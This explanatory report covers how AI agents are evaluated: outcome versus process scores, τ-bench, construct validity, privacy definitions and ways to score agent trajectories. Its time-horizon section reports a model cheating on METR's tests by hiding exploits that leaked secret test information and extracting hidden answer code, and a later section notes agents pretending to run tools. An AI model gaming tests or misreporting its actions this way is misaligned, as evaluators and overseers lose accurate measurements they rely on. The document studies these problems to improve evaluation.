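# Evaluating AI systems on several properties over the whole course of a task

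## What a single success score leaves out

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a job in several steps, usually by calling tools such as a browser or a database. Evaluating an agent means measuring how well it does the job. Most current agents are built around a language model. In *AI Agent Systems*, a survey of the field, Xu (2026) describes how agents work in a cycle. The agent takes in an observation, retrieves what it needs from memory, proposes an action, checks that action against rules and executes it. This changes the environment, and the cycle begins again.

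A model that only answers questions produces text that an evaluator can grade. An agent also changes things outside the conversation, for example by canceling a booking or sending a payment. Two agents can make the same change in very different ways, so an evaluator can look at the result, at how the agent reached it, or at both.

A *task* is one job for an agent, such as handling a customer's request for a refund, and a *run* is one attempt at it. Two runs at the same task can differ because language models normally choose their words partly at random. The *trajectory* is the ordered record of a run's messages, tool calls, tool results and final answer. An *outcome score* depends only on the final answer or the final state of the environment, such as whether the shop's database shows the right refund. A *process score* depends on what happened during the run, such as whether the agent checked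 the customer's identity before issuing the refund.

Each score stands for a *concept*, the property that the evaluators want to measure, such as honesty or privacy. A few lines of code can compute some scores. Others require reading the trajectory, and evaluators often use a *judge* for this, a language model that scores another system's output or trajectory. Evaluators can report the results as a *profile*, a set of scores with one for each concept, or as an *aggregate score*, one number computed from many measurements, such as a success rate over 100 tasks.

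### Scoring the final state

Many agent benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them) use an outcome score alone. A well-known example is τ-bench, pronounced "tau-bench", which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built at the company Sierra. It puts the agent in the place of a customer-service worker, in 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The agent receives a written policy and a set of tools that read from and write to a database. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent cannot see. When the simulated customer ends the conversation, a program computes the score:

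r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database is identical to the single correct one, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed. A run succeeds only if both are 1.

In one of the shop tasks, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. In the correct run, the agent makes exactly one change to the database, returning the bottle for a refund to her credit card, and includes "54.04" and "41.64" somewhere in its messages. It may look things up in any order and word its replies in any way.

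Comparing two databases takes very little compute, and two evaluators who run the comparison get the same answer. It also avoids penalising an agent for taking an unexpected but acceptable route. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) give the general form of the method, *final-state evaluation*, in which a run solves the task if it ends in a state equivalent to the target, so many different trajectories can be correct. New benchmarks still use this method. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) presents 1,000 tasks in which the agent builds a form for the customer to fill in, and the score again requires an exact match with the final database.

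Scoring this way takes little work, but writing the tasks takes careful work. Yao and colleagues had to word each customer's instruction so that only one final database was possible, since a customer who stated no preference between two credit cards could produce two. They ran each shop task more than 40 times with an early agent and inspected every task on which it rarely or never succeeded. Some mistakes remained, and even an objective comparison gives a wrong result when the answer key is wrong. Keren and colleagues report that other researchers later found dozens of invalid tasks in τ-bench, which a verified edition corrected.

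A high success rate also doesn't necessarily carry over to other tasks of the same kind. Keren and colleagues generated harder tasks for the three domains of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with more varied combinations of tools. Gemini-3-Flash succeeded on 82 to 94 per cent of the original tasks, but on 28 to 61 per cent of the new ones.

Better tasks would fix those faults, but not a limitation that Yao and colleagues themselves point out: a score of 1 may be necessary but not sufficient for a successful run. For example, the shop's policy allows a return only after the customer has confirmed it. An agent that issues the return without asking leaves the database in the same state as an agent that asks first, so both score 1.

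The scoring rule misses other kinds of bad conduct for the same reason. Looking up a record doesn't change the database, so an agent that opens the files of three unrelated customers before issuing the right refund loses no marks. The message test checks only for required strings, so an agent could read out another customer's address, or claim to have sent a receipt it never sent, and still pass.

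Final-state scoring catches any breach that shows up in the final state. If an airline agent charges for the wrong number of bags, the wrong number appears in the booking. Designers can also test for unintended changes, as in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write programs to operate everyday applications. They can also build a rule into the tools, as in τ-bench, where a tool returns an error if the payment method is not in the customer's profile. Final-state scoring misses conduct that doesn't affect the final state, such as doing two steps in the wrong order, looking at a private record, or making a false statement in a message. Keren and colleagues write that it also overlooks efficiency and the quality of the interaction. They note that τ-bench supports additional checks on actions and communication, but that most tasks exclude these from the main reward. Their own results use only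 the final state, for simplicity and for comparability with other published figures.

### Three refund agents with different conduct

Suppose a shop tests three refund agents, A, B and C, on the same 100 tasks and records four things about each run. Success means the correct refund reached the correct customer. The identity score shows whether the agent checked who the customer was before paying, as the shop's rules require. The privacy score shows whether the agent shared customers' data only with those entitled to it. The last score shows whether the agent truthfully reported what it had done at the end of the task. Each figure is the number of tasks, out of 100, in which the agent met the standard.

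| Agent | Success | Identity check before paying | Customer privacy | Truthful final report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 96 | 98 | 95 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 90 | 99 |
| C | 99 | 70 | 100 | 100 |

Success is an outcome score and the other three are process scores. The truthfulness of the final report is a process score even though the report is part of the outcome, because checking whether the report is true requires comparing it with the rest of the trajectory.

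A and B have the same success score, but A missed the identity check in 4 tasks and B missed it in 40. B also mishandled private data five times as often as A, though its reports were more often truthful. C leads on three of the four scores, but it skipped the identity check in 30 tasks, which an evaluator who saw only the success scores would have no reason to suspect.

The four totals still don't show how the scores combine on individual tasks. B failed 20 tasks and missed the check in 40. If all 20 failures were among those 40, B made 20 successful refunds without a check; if none were, it made 40. So between a quarter and a half of B's 80 successes broke the shop's rule, and only the results for each task can narrow that range. By the same reasoning, A had between 0 and 4 such successes, and C had either 29 or 30.

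### When the outcome depends on a judgement about the process

In the refund example, anyone can agree that A and B each made 80 correct refunds, whatever they think of the methods. A case from June 2026 shows that an outcome score can depend on what people think of the methods.

The case concerns the *time horizon*, a measure of ability that METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, uses for agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then has the agent attempt each task six times and fits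 a logistic curve to the results. With t for the length of the task in human time, one can write the curve as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the predicted chance of success, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks. It does not mean that the agent can work alone for two hours, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. The June figures are based on Time Horizon 1.1, a set of mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that METR (2026) had enlarged from 170 to 228. METR designed the tasks so that a program can check whether a run succeeded, so the underlying measurement is an outcome score much like that of τ-bench.

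METR applied the method to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, before its release. It detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected constraints. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden exploits that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

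A program that checks only the result may accept such a run. METR then has to decide how to treat it, and it published three versions of the estimate, each treating such runs differently.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
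| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is at least 23 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs of the same model. This gap is far larger than the method's usual error. In a note that METR (2026) published in January, one of the original paper's main authors put that error at a factor of about two in each direction, and more for recent models. The estimate of 71 hours also lies well outside the confidence interval around 11.3 hours. METR computes these intervals by resampling the data, which shows how much the estimate would vary with other tasks but leaves the treatment of cheating fixed.

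The three treatments measure somewhat different things. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules, but it may understate ability, since a model that took a forbidden shortcut might also have succeeded without it. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding the runs removed all the data for several especially informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit of the interval rises to 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three results a robust measurement of the model's capabilities, and it regards any value above 16 hours as unreliable with this set of tasks. It relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the post, though METR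 states that the review did not change its conclusions.

Applying any of these treatments requires first finding the cheating, which often isn't visible in the final answer. METR searches the runs with language models, with keywords and by hand, then several human reviewers examine the flagged runs and settle the scores, so its outcome score already includes a judgement about process. That judgement also depends on how clearly the task's rules were stated, and METR believes the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

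Recent models differ widely in how often they cheat. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which retells a TechCrunch report, gives figures from a later test by the start-up Gray Swan. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8 per cent and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 per cent. Those rates may not hold on other tasks, but if differences of similar size did, a ranking by raw success would favour the models that cheat most.

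For some tasks, no program can judge success, so even the outcome score is an expert's opinion. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, extended the measurements. The new tasks include longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. The staff considered none of them useful.

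### The earlier case against aggregate scores

Researchers objected to single scores before these agent benchmarks existed. In April 2023, a year before τ-bench, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues published *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* in *Science*. They objected that researchers reported performance mainly as aggregate scores, which hide where a system does well and where it fails, and seldom released the results for individual test items, which others would need to find those differences. The problem was already known from commercial face classifiers, whose respectable overall accuracy had concealed much higher error rates for darker-skinned women.

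Burnell and colleagues recommended that researchers break results down by the features of the test items that might affect performance, and that they publish the result for every item. Publishing every result matters because the people who run an evaluation cannot foresee every question others will have. A later researcher can use those results to test a new suspicion without running the system again.

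An agent's result on one task is a trajectory with several scores, whereas the result for a model answering one question is little more than an answer and a mark. The agent's result takes more storage and may contain private data. Xu advises evaluators of agents to report not only the success rate but also cost and delay, the completeness of the record, robustness when conditions vary, and violations of safety rules. If a shop kept such results for each refund task, it could count how many of B's 80 correct refunds went out without an identity check. From the totals alone, it could tell only that the number is between 20 and 40.

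## Defining the properties to be measured

In the refund example, agent B scored 90 out of 100 for customer privacy, but the same behaviour could get a different score if the evaluators defined a breach differently. B might score 97 if they counted only messages that gave one customer's data to another, and 60 if they also counted every record that B opened without needing it.

Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied the social sciences' distinction between a property and the procedure for measuring it to research on fair algorithms. They call the property a *construct*, while others call it a concept. Researchers cannot directly observe properties such as a teacher's effectiveness or a person's social standing, so they infer them from things they can observe, such as pupils' test scores or income. The distinction matters because these inferences rest on assumptions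 that may be wrong.

One of their examples comes from American healthcare, where software helps to choose which patients with complex conditions should receive extra support. The designers wanted to find patients with the greatest care needs and used the cost of care as a stand-in. But patients with less access to care cost less than equally ill patients with more access. Other researchers examined one such model and found that only 18 per cent of the patients it selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not equally healthy. Checking how accurately the model predicted costs would not have exposed the problem, because the error was using cost to measure need.

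### From a broad idea to a number

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) applies this thinking to generative AI, using a four-level framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. The *background concept* is everything people might mean by a word such as "privacy". The *systematized concept* is one explicit definition, which connects the idea to things an observer can see. The *instrument* is whatever produces the measurements, such as guidelines for human annotators, a classifier or a judge. The *measurements* are the resulting labels and numbers.

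Their main example is measuring how much of a system's output demeans social groups. They first choose the groups, then list patterns of language that demean them, such as comparing a group to animals or to a disease. Each pattern becomes an *indicator*, a variable that counts how often the pattern occurs in an output, and the sum of the counts is the measurement. These steps make up the definition. The evaluators then decide who will do the counting and write guidelines for them.

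Something can go wrong at each transition. When evaluators turn the background concept into a definition, they can leave out something important. For example, people with disabilities might point out that the list omits the habit of calling them "inspirational". More careful counting would not fix this, because the annotators would still be using an incomplete list.

The measurement procedure can fail to match the definition. A bug might drop one pattern from the sum. In the refund example, the definition of privacy might cover the notes the agent writes for other staff, while the judge sees only the agent's messages to the customer.

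Evaluators can go wrong when taking measurements by applying a sound instrument to the wrong data. For example, if a shop scores only successful refunds, it won't learn what its AI agent does with customers' data when a refund fails.

Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instrument. Their examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models. Both contain pairs of almost identical sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype more strongly, and a model does badly if it tends to rate that sentence as more probable. Both tests define a stereotype in general terms, but neither definition explains how to recognise one. The crowdworkers who helped build the tests therefore had to rely on their own understanding, and they may have disagreed about whether a true generalisation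 about a group is a stereotype. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues had already found in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021) that such benchmarks often lack a clear statement of what they measure.

*CrowS-Pairs* (2020) reports that crowdworkers accepted 80 per cent of a sample of its examples as valid, compared with 62 per cent for StereoSet. This suggests that the examples match some widely shared idea of a stereotype, but without a definition nobody can tell which idea. Validating an instrument only against labelled data has the same weakness, because the labels may rest on the same unstated definition.

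### Defining privacy for the refund agent

Two people can share a definition of a concept and still understand a measurement of it differently. In *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities*, Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) offer the template "measure the [amount] of a [concept] in [instances] from a [population]". They argue that evaluators have to define all four parts and turn them into procedures with equal care.

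"The refund agent respects privacy" names a concept but specifies nothing else, and even the concept is unclear. Suppose a customer wants to return a kettle and mentions that she is in hospital until Friday. The agent tells the warehouse, "Customer in hospital, collect after Friday." One reader may see no breach because the warehouse belongs to the shop, while another may object that the warehouse needed only the date.

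Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity* gives a way to settle this. As *Capable but Careless* (2026) summarises it, privacy means that information flows appropriately, given the norms about who may receive it, in what form and for what purpose. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, adds that many breaches by agents involve sharing information inappropriately rather than revealing secrets. The shop already knew about the hospital stay, but the warehouse had no use for that information. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) describes the same behaviour in a healthcare task, where a model copied clinical and payment details into an administrative handover. Models tended to treat any fact from earlier in the task as available for later steps.

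With this theory, the shop can fill in the template.

| Part | First attempt | Revised definition |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | How well | The percentage of runs with at least one breach |
| Concept | Respects privacy | A breach is a step in which the agent requests customer data that the refund does not require, or passes customer data to someone who does not need it for the refund. A written list gives the data that each recipient needs |
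| Instances | What the agent does | Complete trajectories, including tool calls and internal notes |
| Population | Refunds | All refund requests from ordinary customers in one month |

Now both readers can look up the warehouse on the list, find "address, item, collection date", and label the message a breach. Searching for every order sent to the customer's street is also a breach, because the agent needs only one order for the refund. If the agent asks for one order and the database returns the customer's whole history, the agent hasn't committed a breach, though the shop may want to fix the database. New cases will still cause disagreement. Wallach and colleagues recommend pilot studies to find ambiguities before the real measurement, and Chouldechova and colleagues allow for revising any part of the definition when problems appear later.

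The choice of instance can change a label. "Yes, that's right" looks harmless to an annotator who sees only the agent's reply, but it is a serious breach of privacy if the customer had just asked whether his former wife lives at a certain address.

The choice of population can change the total even when every label is correct. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that evaluators who collect data by *red teaming*, or deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour, are likely to vastly overestimate how often it occurs in normal use. A new agent has no customers yet, so evaluators often simulate them with a language model, as τ-bench does. They can't replay old conversations instead, because what a customer says depends on what the agent has just said. Wallach and colleagues accept simulation but stress that evaluators need to check whether the simulated conversations resemble real ones.

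### Counting by step, run or customer

Suppose that each of B's 100 runs had 20 steps and each of its ten bad runs contained a single privacy breach. B then breached privacy in 0.5 per cent of its steps and 10 per cent of its runs. If the 100 requests came from 20 customers with five requests each, the ten bad runs could have affected as few as two customers (10 per cent) or as many as ten (50 per cent).

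Each way of counting suits a different purpose. A rate per step helps a developer find the faulty action, but an agent can lower it by taking more harmless steps. A rate per run is easy to compare with the success rate, but it treats a run with twelve breaches like a run with one. Counting customers comes closest to what a regular customer wants to know, though the person whose data the agent exposed may be someone else.

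*AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the measured rate of privacy violations depends on which steps evaluators include. It uses 62 scenarios about a fictional user, Emma, whose assistant can read her email, calendar, contacts and files. In one, Emma asks the assistant to tell her manager that she is ill, and her calendar contains a fertility appointment. The researchers tested seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all now superseded. The final message broke a privacy norm in 24 to 40 per cent of scenarios, depending on the model. When the researchers counted every transfer of information along the way, about 82 to 94 per cent of scenarios contained a violation.

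The larger figures partly reflect a broader definition of a violation. Most of the violations arose where Emma's own request contained more than the task needed or where a tool returned more than it should have, and a smaller share came from the agents' own excessive queries. The shop's definition above would not count what a tool returned unasked against the agent, so it would produce a lower number from the same trajectories. A definition of "the whole system respects privacy" would include those violations.

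The detection method also affected the results. Ngong and colleagues found violations before the final message in 61 per cent of scenarios with GPT-4.1 when they searched for keywords, and in 92 per cent when they used a judge. They conclude that keyword searches miss violations that depend on context. That is plausible, but the gap could also arise if the judge reported violations where there were none.

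### Reliability and construct validity

An instrument is *reliable* if it gives similar results for similar inputs. Jacobs and Wallach concentrate on *test–retest reliability*, which means that repeated measurements agree as long as the thing measured has not changed. They describe an experienced New York teacher who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, under a model that inferred his effectiveness from his pupils' test results. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. An agent's behaviour varies between runs, so an evaluator has to score the same trajectory twice to test the instrument alone.

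Reliability is not sufficient. Jacobs and Wallach write the nth measurement of a person's height as

ĥₙ = h + εₙ

where h is the true height and εₙ is the error. If the errors are random and average zero, the mean of many measurements approaches h. If they lean in one direction, as when people exaggerate their height on dating websites, more measurements give a more stable wrong answer. A judge that never sees internal notes has the same fault, and scoring every trajectory ten times would not correct it.

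*Construct validity* is how well an instrument measures the concept it is supposed to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, each providing a different kind of evidence.

| Aspect | What it means for the refund agent's privacy score |
|---|---|
| Face validity | The scores look plausible to people who know the work |
| Content validity | The definition and the instrument cover all the relevant parts of privacy, and nothing else |
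| Convergent validity | The scores agree with those of another validated instrument for privacy |
| Discriminant validity | The scores follow those for other concepts, such as politeness, only as far as the concepts are related |
| Predictive validity | The scores predict related facts that the instrument did not use, such as complaints about data |
| Hypothesis validity | The scores support what people already have good reason to believe about privacy breaches |
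| Consequential validity | Using the scores has acceptable effects on customers, staff and others |

Content validity requires evaluators to say which meaning they chose if the concept is disputed, include the right observations, and combine them in a way that fits the concept. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes a common failure, in which an evaluation covers only the part of the concept that is easy to measure. For the refund agent, that part would be the messages to customers.

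Jacobs and Wallach point out that agreement between two instruments can hide a mistake they share. For example, two programs for predicting reoffending will probably agree if both treat arrests as crimes. Statistical tests of convergent and discriminant validity therefore work best after evaluators have examined the definition. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies a similar standard, giving its best grade for construct validity only to studies that define their concept precisely and distinguish it from related ones, for example strategic deception from sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

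### Drafting definitions with AI

Writing a good definition takes a lot of expert work, which is one reason that researchers skip it. Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, tested whether language models can help. They designed a standard format, the *concept spec*, which consists of patterns that together describe how a concept can appear in a system's output. Each pattern has four components:

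P = ⟨T, K, Z, Θ⟩

T is a template sentence with *slots* to fill in. K is a set of key terms and their definitions. Z gives the permitted values for each slot, and Θ lists the theories that justify the pattern. In the refund example, a template might be "the agent sends [data type] to [recipient] for [purpose]", with "warehouse" as one permitted value for [recipient].

They built two systems on OpenAI's o3 model. The direct system wrote a concept spec from a single prompt. The multi-agent system researched the literature, simulated a discussion among experts over several rounds, and then repeatedly drafted and criticised the spec. For comparison, they also translated definitions from published papers into the same format by hand. One expert rated the three specs for hate-based rhetoric from 1 to 5, and another did the same for digital empathy. Each expert spent about 15 hours.

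| Concept and quality | Direct | Multi-agent | From published paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-based rhetoric: clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hate-based rhetoric: ease of turning it into an instrument | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Hate-based rhetoric: fineness of distinctions | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Digital empathy: clarity | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Digital empathy: ease of turning it into an instrument | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Digital empathy: fineness of distinctions | 3 | 4 | 1 |

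The low marks for the published definitions don't show that the AI systems did better than human experts, since nobody had written those papers to fit this format. The AI-written specs also had serious faults. One defined a target group by a list of protected characteristics, then left some of them out of the permitted values and added migration status, which wasn't in the definition. Another entry defined race and ethnicity as references to groups by race and ethnicity. A third reduced emotional support to a search for phrases such as "here for you", which is easy for a program to apply but doesn't help a reader understand what support is.

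Unlike the direct system, the multi-agent system left a record of how it reached its definitions. The experts still rated its documentation of sources below that of the published papers, by 3 to 4 for hate-based rhetoric and 2 to 5 for empathy. The logs of the simulated discussions ran to more than a hundred pages each, so the experts could not check them thoroughly.

Agarwal and colleagues also measured how far the specs agreed about real texts. GPT-5.4 labelled 2,000 social media posts and 764 samples of conversation with each spec in turn. A statistical model then tried to predict the labels of one spec from those of another. For each label, the score was

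recoverability = 1 − CE / H

where H is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and CE is the prediction error that remains, both in bits. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the other spec's labels did not help at all. The highest overall score for any pair was 0.505. For empathy, the direct and multi-agent specs predicted each other with scores of only 0.277 and 0.317, although both systems had started from the same short description and used the same model. Part of the gap may come from inconsistent labelling, because a second model agreed only moderately with GPT-5.4's labels.

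The study covered only two concepts and two experts, both co-authors of the paper, which is too few for a general verdict, and the researchers did not test whether the specs lead to better measurements. The results do support using AI for first drafts that people then correct. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026), on measurement in economics, reaches the compatible view that a model can easily draft many plausible definitions that draw a concept's boundary in different places, but cannot identify which one answers the research question.

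### Choosing the concepts

Evaluators have to choose a concept before they can define it, and Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that their template doesn't help with that choice. Past choices are a poor guide. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers, most of them published between 2017 and 2023, and sorted them under 11 ethical principles. Fairness accounted for 46 per cent of the measures, transparency for 21, privacy for 14 and trust for 11. The other seven principles, which include dignity and responsibility, together made up about 10 per cent. Most measures assessed only a model or its output. A shop that copied this list would have no score for identity checks, because the need for them comes from the shop's own rules.

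Researchers and evaluators usually decide what to measure themselves. In *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) criticise them for often doing this ad hoc, even though the communities that AI affects hold conflicting ideas of fairness. A shop, for example, could start from its policy, the law and past complaints, then ask customers and staff what is missing. Customers can also write criteria themselves.

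No formula gives the right number of concepts, but a practical test is to imagine an agent that does badly on one concept and well on all the others. If the shop would then act differently, that concept deserves its own score. Agent C, which had excellent results but missed 30 identity checks, shows that the identity check passes this test. However, each concept adds work because it needs its own definition, instrument and validation. Agarwal and colleagues' experts needed about 15 hours just to review three definitions of one concept.

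Sometimes one word covers several concepts. Wallach and colleagues observe that tests of "mathematical reasoning" variously measure whether the answers are right, the steps are right, or the steps are redundant. A model could do well on one and badly on another, so naming and scoring them separately is clearer. "Privacy" in the refund example could likewise be split into "opens only necessary records" and "shares data only with those who need it".

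Fairness is harder to split, because people disagree about values as well as words. Truong and colleagues separate three things: the benefit or harm that people receive, the factors that may justify a difference, and the factors that may not. A system is fair in their sense if

F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

That is, people with the same justifying factors d face the same distribution of benefit or harm b, whichever groups s and s′ they belong to. If one manager thinks loyal customers deserve faster refunds and another does not, the formula shows that they disagree about whether loyalty belongs in d, but it doesn't settle which of them is right.

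### Writing down a disputed idea

A written definition can do harm. Once a shop adopts one, its developers will build agents to satisfy it and may pay less attention than before to whatever it omits. Jacobs and Wallach describe how American schools encouraged teachers to teach to the test by judging them on test-based scores. They also argue that measurements shape how people understand the concept being measured. If people disagree about what a concept such as fairness means, a written definition could settle the dispute in favour of whoever wrote the definition.

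Leaving the definition unwritten doesn't avoid this danger, because every instrument relies on some definition anyway. The crowdworkers behind StereoSet had to decide whether true generalisations count as stereotypes, and readers of the scores cannot see or challenge those decisions. The documentation for COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Because this definition was in writing, critics could point out that it counts false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest, although courts still used the scores.

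An explicit definition is therefore the better choice, as long as people can change it. After a change, B's 90 under the old definition can't be compared with an 85 under the new one, but a shop that has kept its trajectories can rescore the old runs under the new definition. If people still disagree about what privacy means, the shop can score the agents under both definitions. If A scores higher than B under both, the shop can prefer A on privacy without settling the disagreement. If the ranking differs, the shop has to decide which kind of privacy matters more.

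## Scoring the steps of a run

A rule such as "check the customer's identity before paying" applies to the steps of a run, so evaluators need a record of those steps and a way to score it. Different scoring methods can give the same run very different results, even when everyone agrees on the definition.

### What to log

Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, define the trajectory of a coding agent as a sequence of triples:

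T = [(t₁, a₁, r₁), …, (tₙ, aₙ, rₙ)]

Here t is the agent's written reasoning, a is an action such as running a test, and r is the result the tool returned. The researchers converted the logs of three coding agents into this format and studied 120 runs with 2,822 steps. Failing runs tended to repeat the same action without following it up, or to produce fixes without testing them in between. An evaluator can find such patterns only in a log that keeps every action and result in order. The conversion took some guesswork, because one agent's logs didn't clearly separate reasoning from actions and 8.3 per cent of all actions fitted none of the researchers' eight categories.

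The reasoning is the agent's own account of what it is doing, while the tool calls and results come from the software around it, so the two can disagree. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, saw agents pretend to run code or read a website. They therefore instructed their judge to check every claimed tool call against the list of actual calls, and to assume that any call not on the list never happened. A stated plan to use a tool did not count as a call.

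For the refund agent, a sufficient log would contain, in order, every tool call with its inputs, every result or error message, and every message or internal note with its recipient. It should also list the tools the agent had, because a judge might otherwise fault the agent for ignoring a tool that wasn't available. The shop can record all this for its own agent, but a customer who sees only the chat cannot.

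### Four ways to score a log

| Method | Input | Calculation | Output | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference path | The log and one correct sequence of steps | Count the steps that match | Percentage matched | A sound route scores badly because it is different |
| Milestones | The log and a set of necessary intermediate results | Check which ones the agent reached, and in what order | Share reached, or a score for each stage | A sound route bypasses a supposedly necessary milestone |
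| Checklist | The log and yes/no questions written for the task | Answer each question and average the answers | Percentage of "yes" answers | A question demands a tool or source that didn't matter |
| State tracking | A record of the task's state after each action | Apply fixed rules to the sequence of states | Events, such as "found the right item" | The record shows what was on the page, which the agent may not have read |

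Suppose the reference path for a refund has five steps: check the customer's identity, look up the order, get the customer's confirmation, pay the refund and report it. In one run, the agent looks up the order before checking the identity, which the shop's rules allow. In another, it never checks the identity but does the other four steps in sequence.

Comparing steps position by position gives the first run 3 out of 5 and the second 0. A more lenient method counts the longest series of reference steps that the agent performed in the right order, ignoring gaps. This method gives both runs 4 out of 5, so a harmless change of order lowers the score as much as a missing identity check. Ignoring order gives the first run full marks, but it would also give full marks to a run that checked the identity after paying.

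### Checking milestones

Milestones solve this problem by specifying which steps must come before others. The shop can require the identity check, order lookup and confirmation, in any order, before the refund, and the report after it. The first run then reaches all five milestones, but the second reaches only two, because a refund without an identity check doesn't count, and neither does the report that depends on it.

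Someone has to work out these dependencies for every task. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DynSTEER*, use a language model for this. It reads the instruction, the list of tools and some information about the starting state, but not the solution, and drafts about six plans. A program rejects plans that name nonexistent tools or contain circular dependencies. A milestone survives if it appears in a majority of the remaining plans, which should remove steps that only some valid routes need. During a run, the milestones the agent can reach next are

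F = {m not yet reached : every predecessor of m has been reached}

Each time the agent appears to reach one, DynSTEER scores the stage leading up to it on up to seven qualities, including progress, safety, efficiency and recovery from errors. The stage score is a weighted average, and the weights change during the run. If a quality has weight w, score s and uncertainty u in one stage, its weight in the next is proportional to

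w × exp((1 − s) + u)

For example, suppose two qualities start with equal weights, score 0.9 and 0.3, and have no uncertainty. Their next weights are about 0.35 and 0.65. If the agent then performs exactly as before, its stage score falls from 0.60 to 0.51. The change in weights draws attention to weak points, but two agents' scores can then be averages with different weights.

Shi and colleagues tested the method on recorded runs by four models from DeepSeek and Qwen. The tasks came from ToolSandbox, a benchmark of jobs involving tools such as calendars and messages, and SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. From ToolSandbox they used the 509 jobs that run entirely on local software, without live online services. They report that DynSTEER improved "discriminability" by over 85 per cent compared with scoring each run as a whole. They define this as

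DS = (σ / μ) × √(share of model pairs more than 1 point apart)

where μ is the mean of the models' scores on a scale of 0 to 100 and σ is their standard deviation. DS nearly doubled on ToolSandbox, from 0.0270 to 0.0500, and on SWE-bench Pro it went from 0.0324 to 0.0857. The second result rests on only 39 tasks, because the software environments for the rest of a sample of 100 failed to load.

A higher DS means that the models' scores are further apart, not that they are more accurate. A judge biased against one model could produce the same effect. DynSTEER also changed the order of the models. On SWE-bench Pro, it ranked DeepSeek-V4-Pro second, while whole-run scoring ranked it last, and we can't tell from the wider spread which ranking is right.

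Much of the gain came from stopping runs early. DynSTEER stops a run after a forbidden action, a stage score below 0.40, or 16 observations without progress. In a test on 100 ToolSandbox tasks, DS was 0.0528 with early stopping, 0.0286 without it, and 0.0228 for whole-run scoring. Shi and colleagues replayed complete runs and calculated that early stopping would have saved 17.74 per cent of all steps on ToolSandbox.

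In one of those runs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to set a reminder and succeeded after four faulty tool calls. Whole-run scoring gave it a perfect 1.0, while DynSTEER scored one stage at 0.272 and would have stopped the run. The researchers treat the success as a fluke that whole-run scoring overrates. That may be fair, but the stopping rule is meant for runs that can't recover, and this run recovered.

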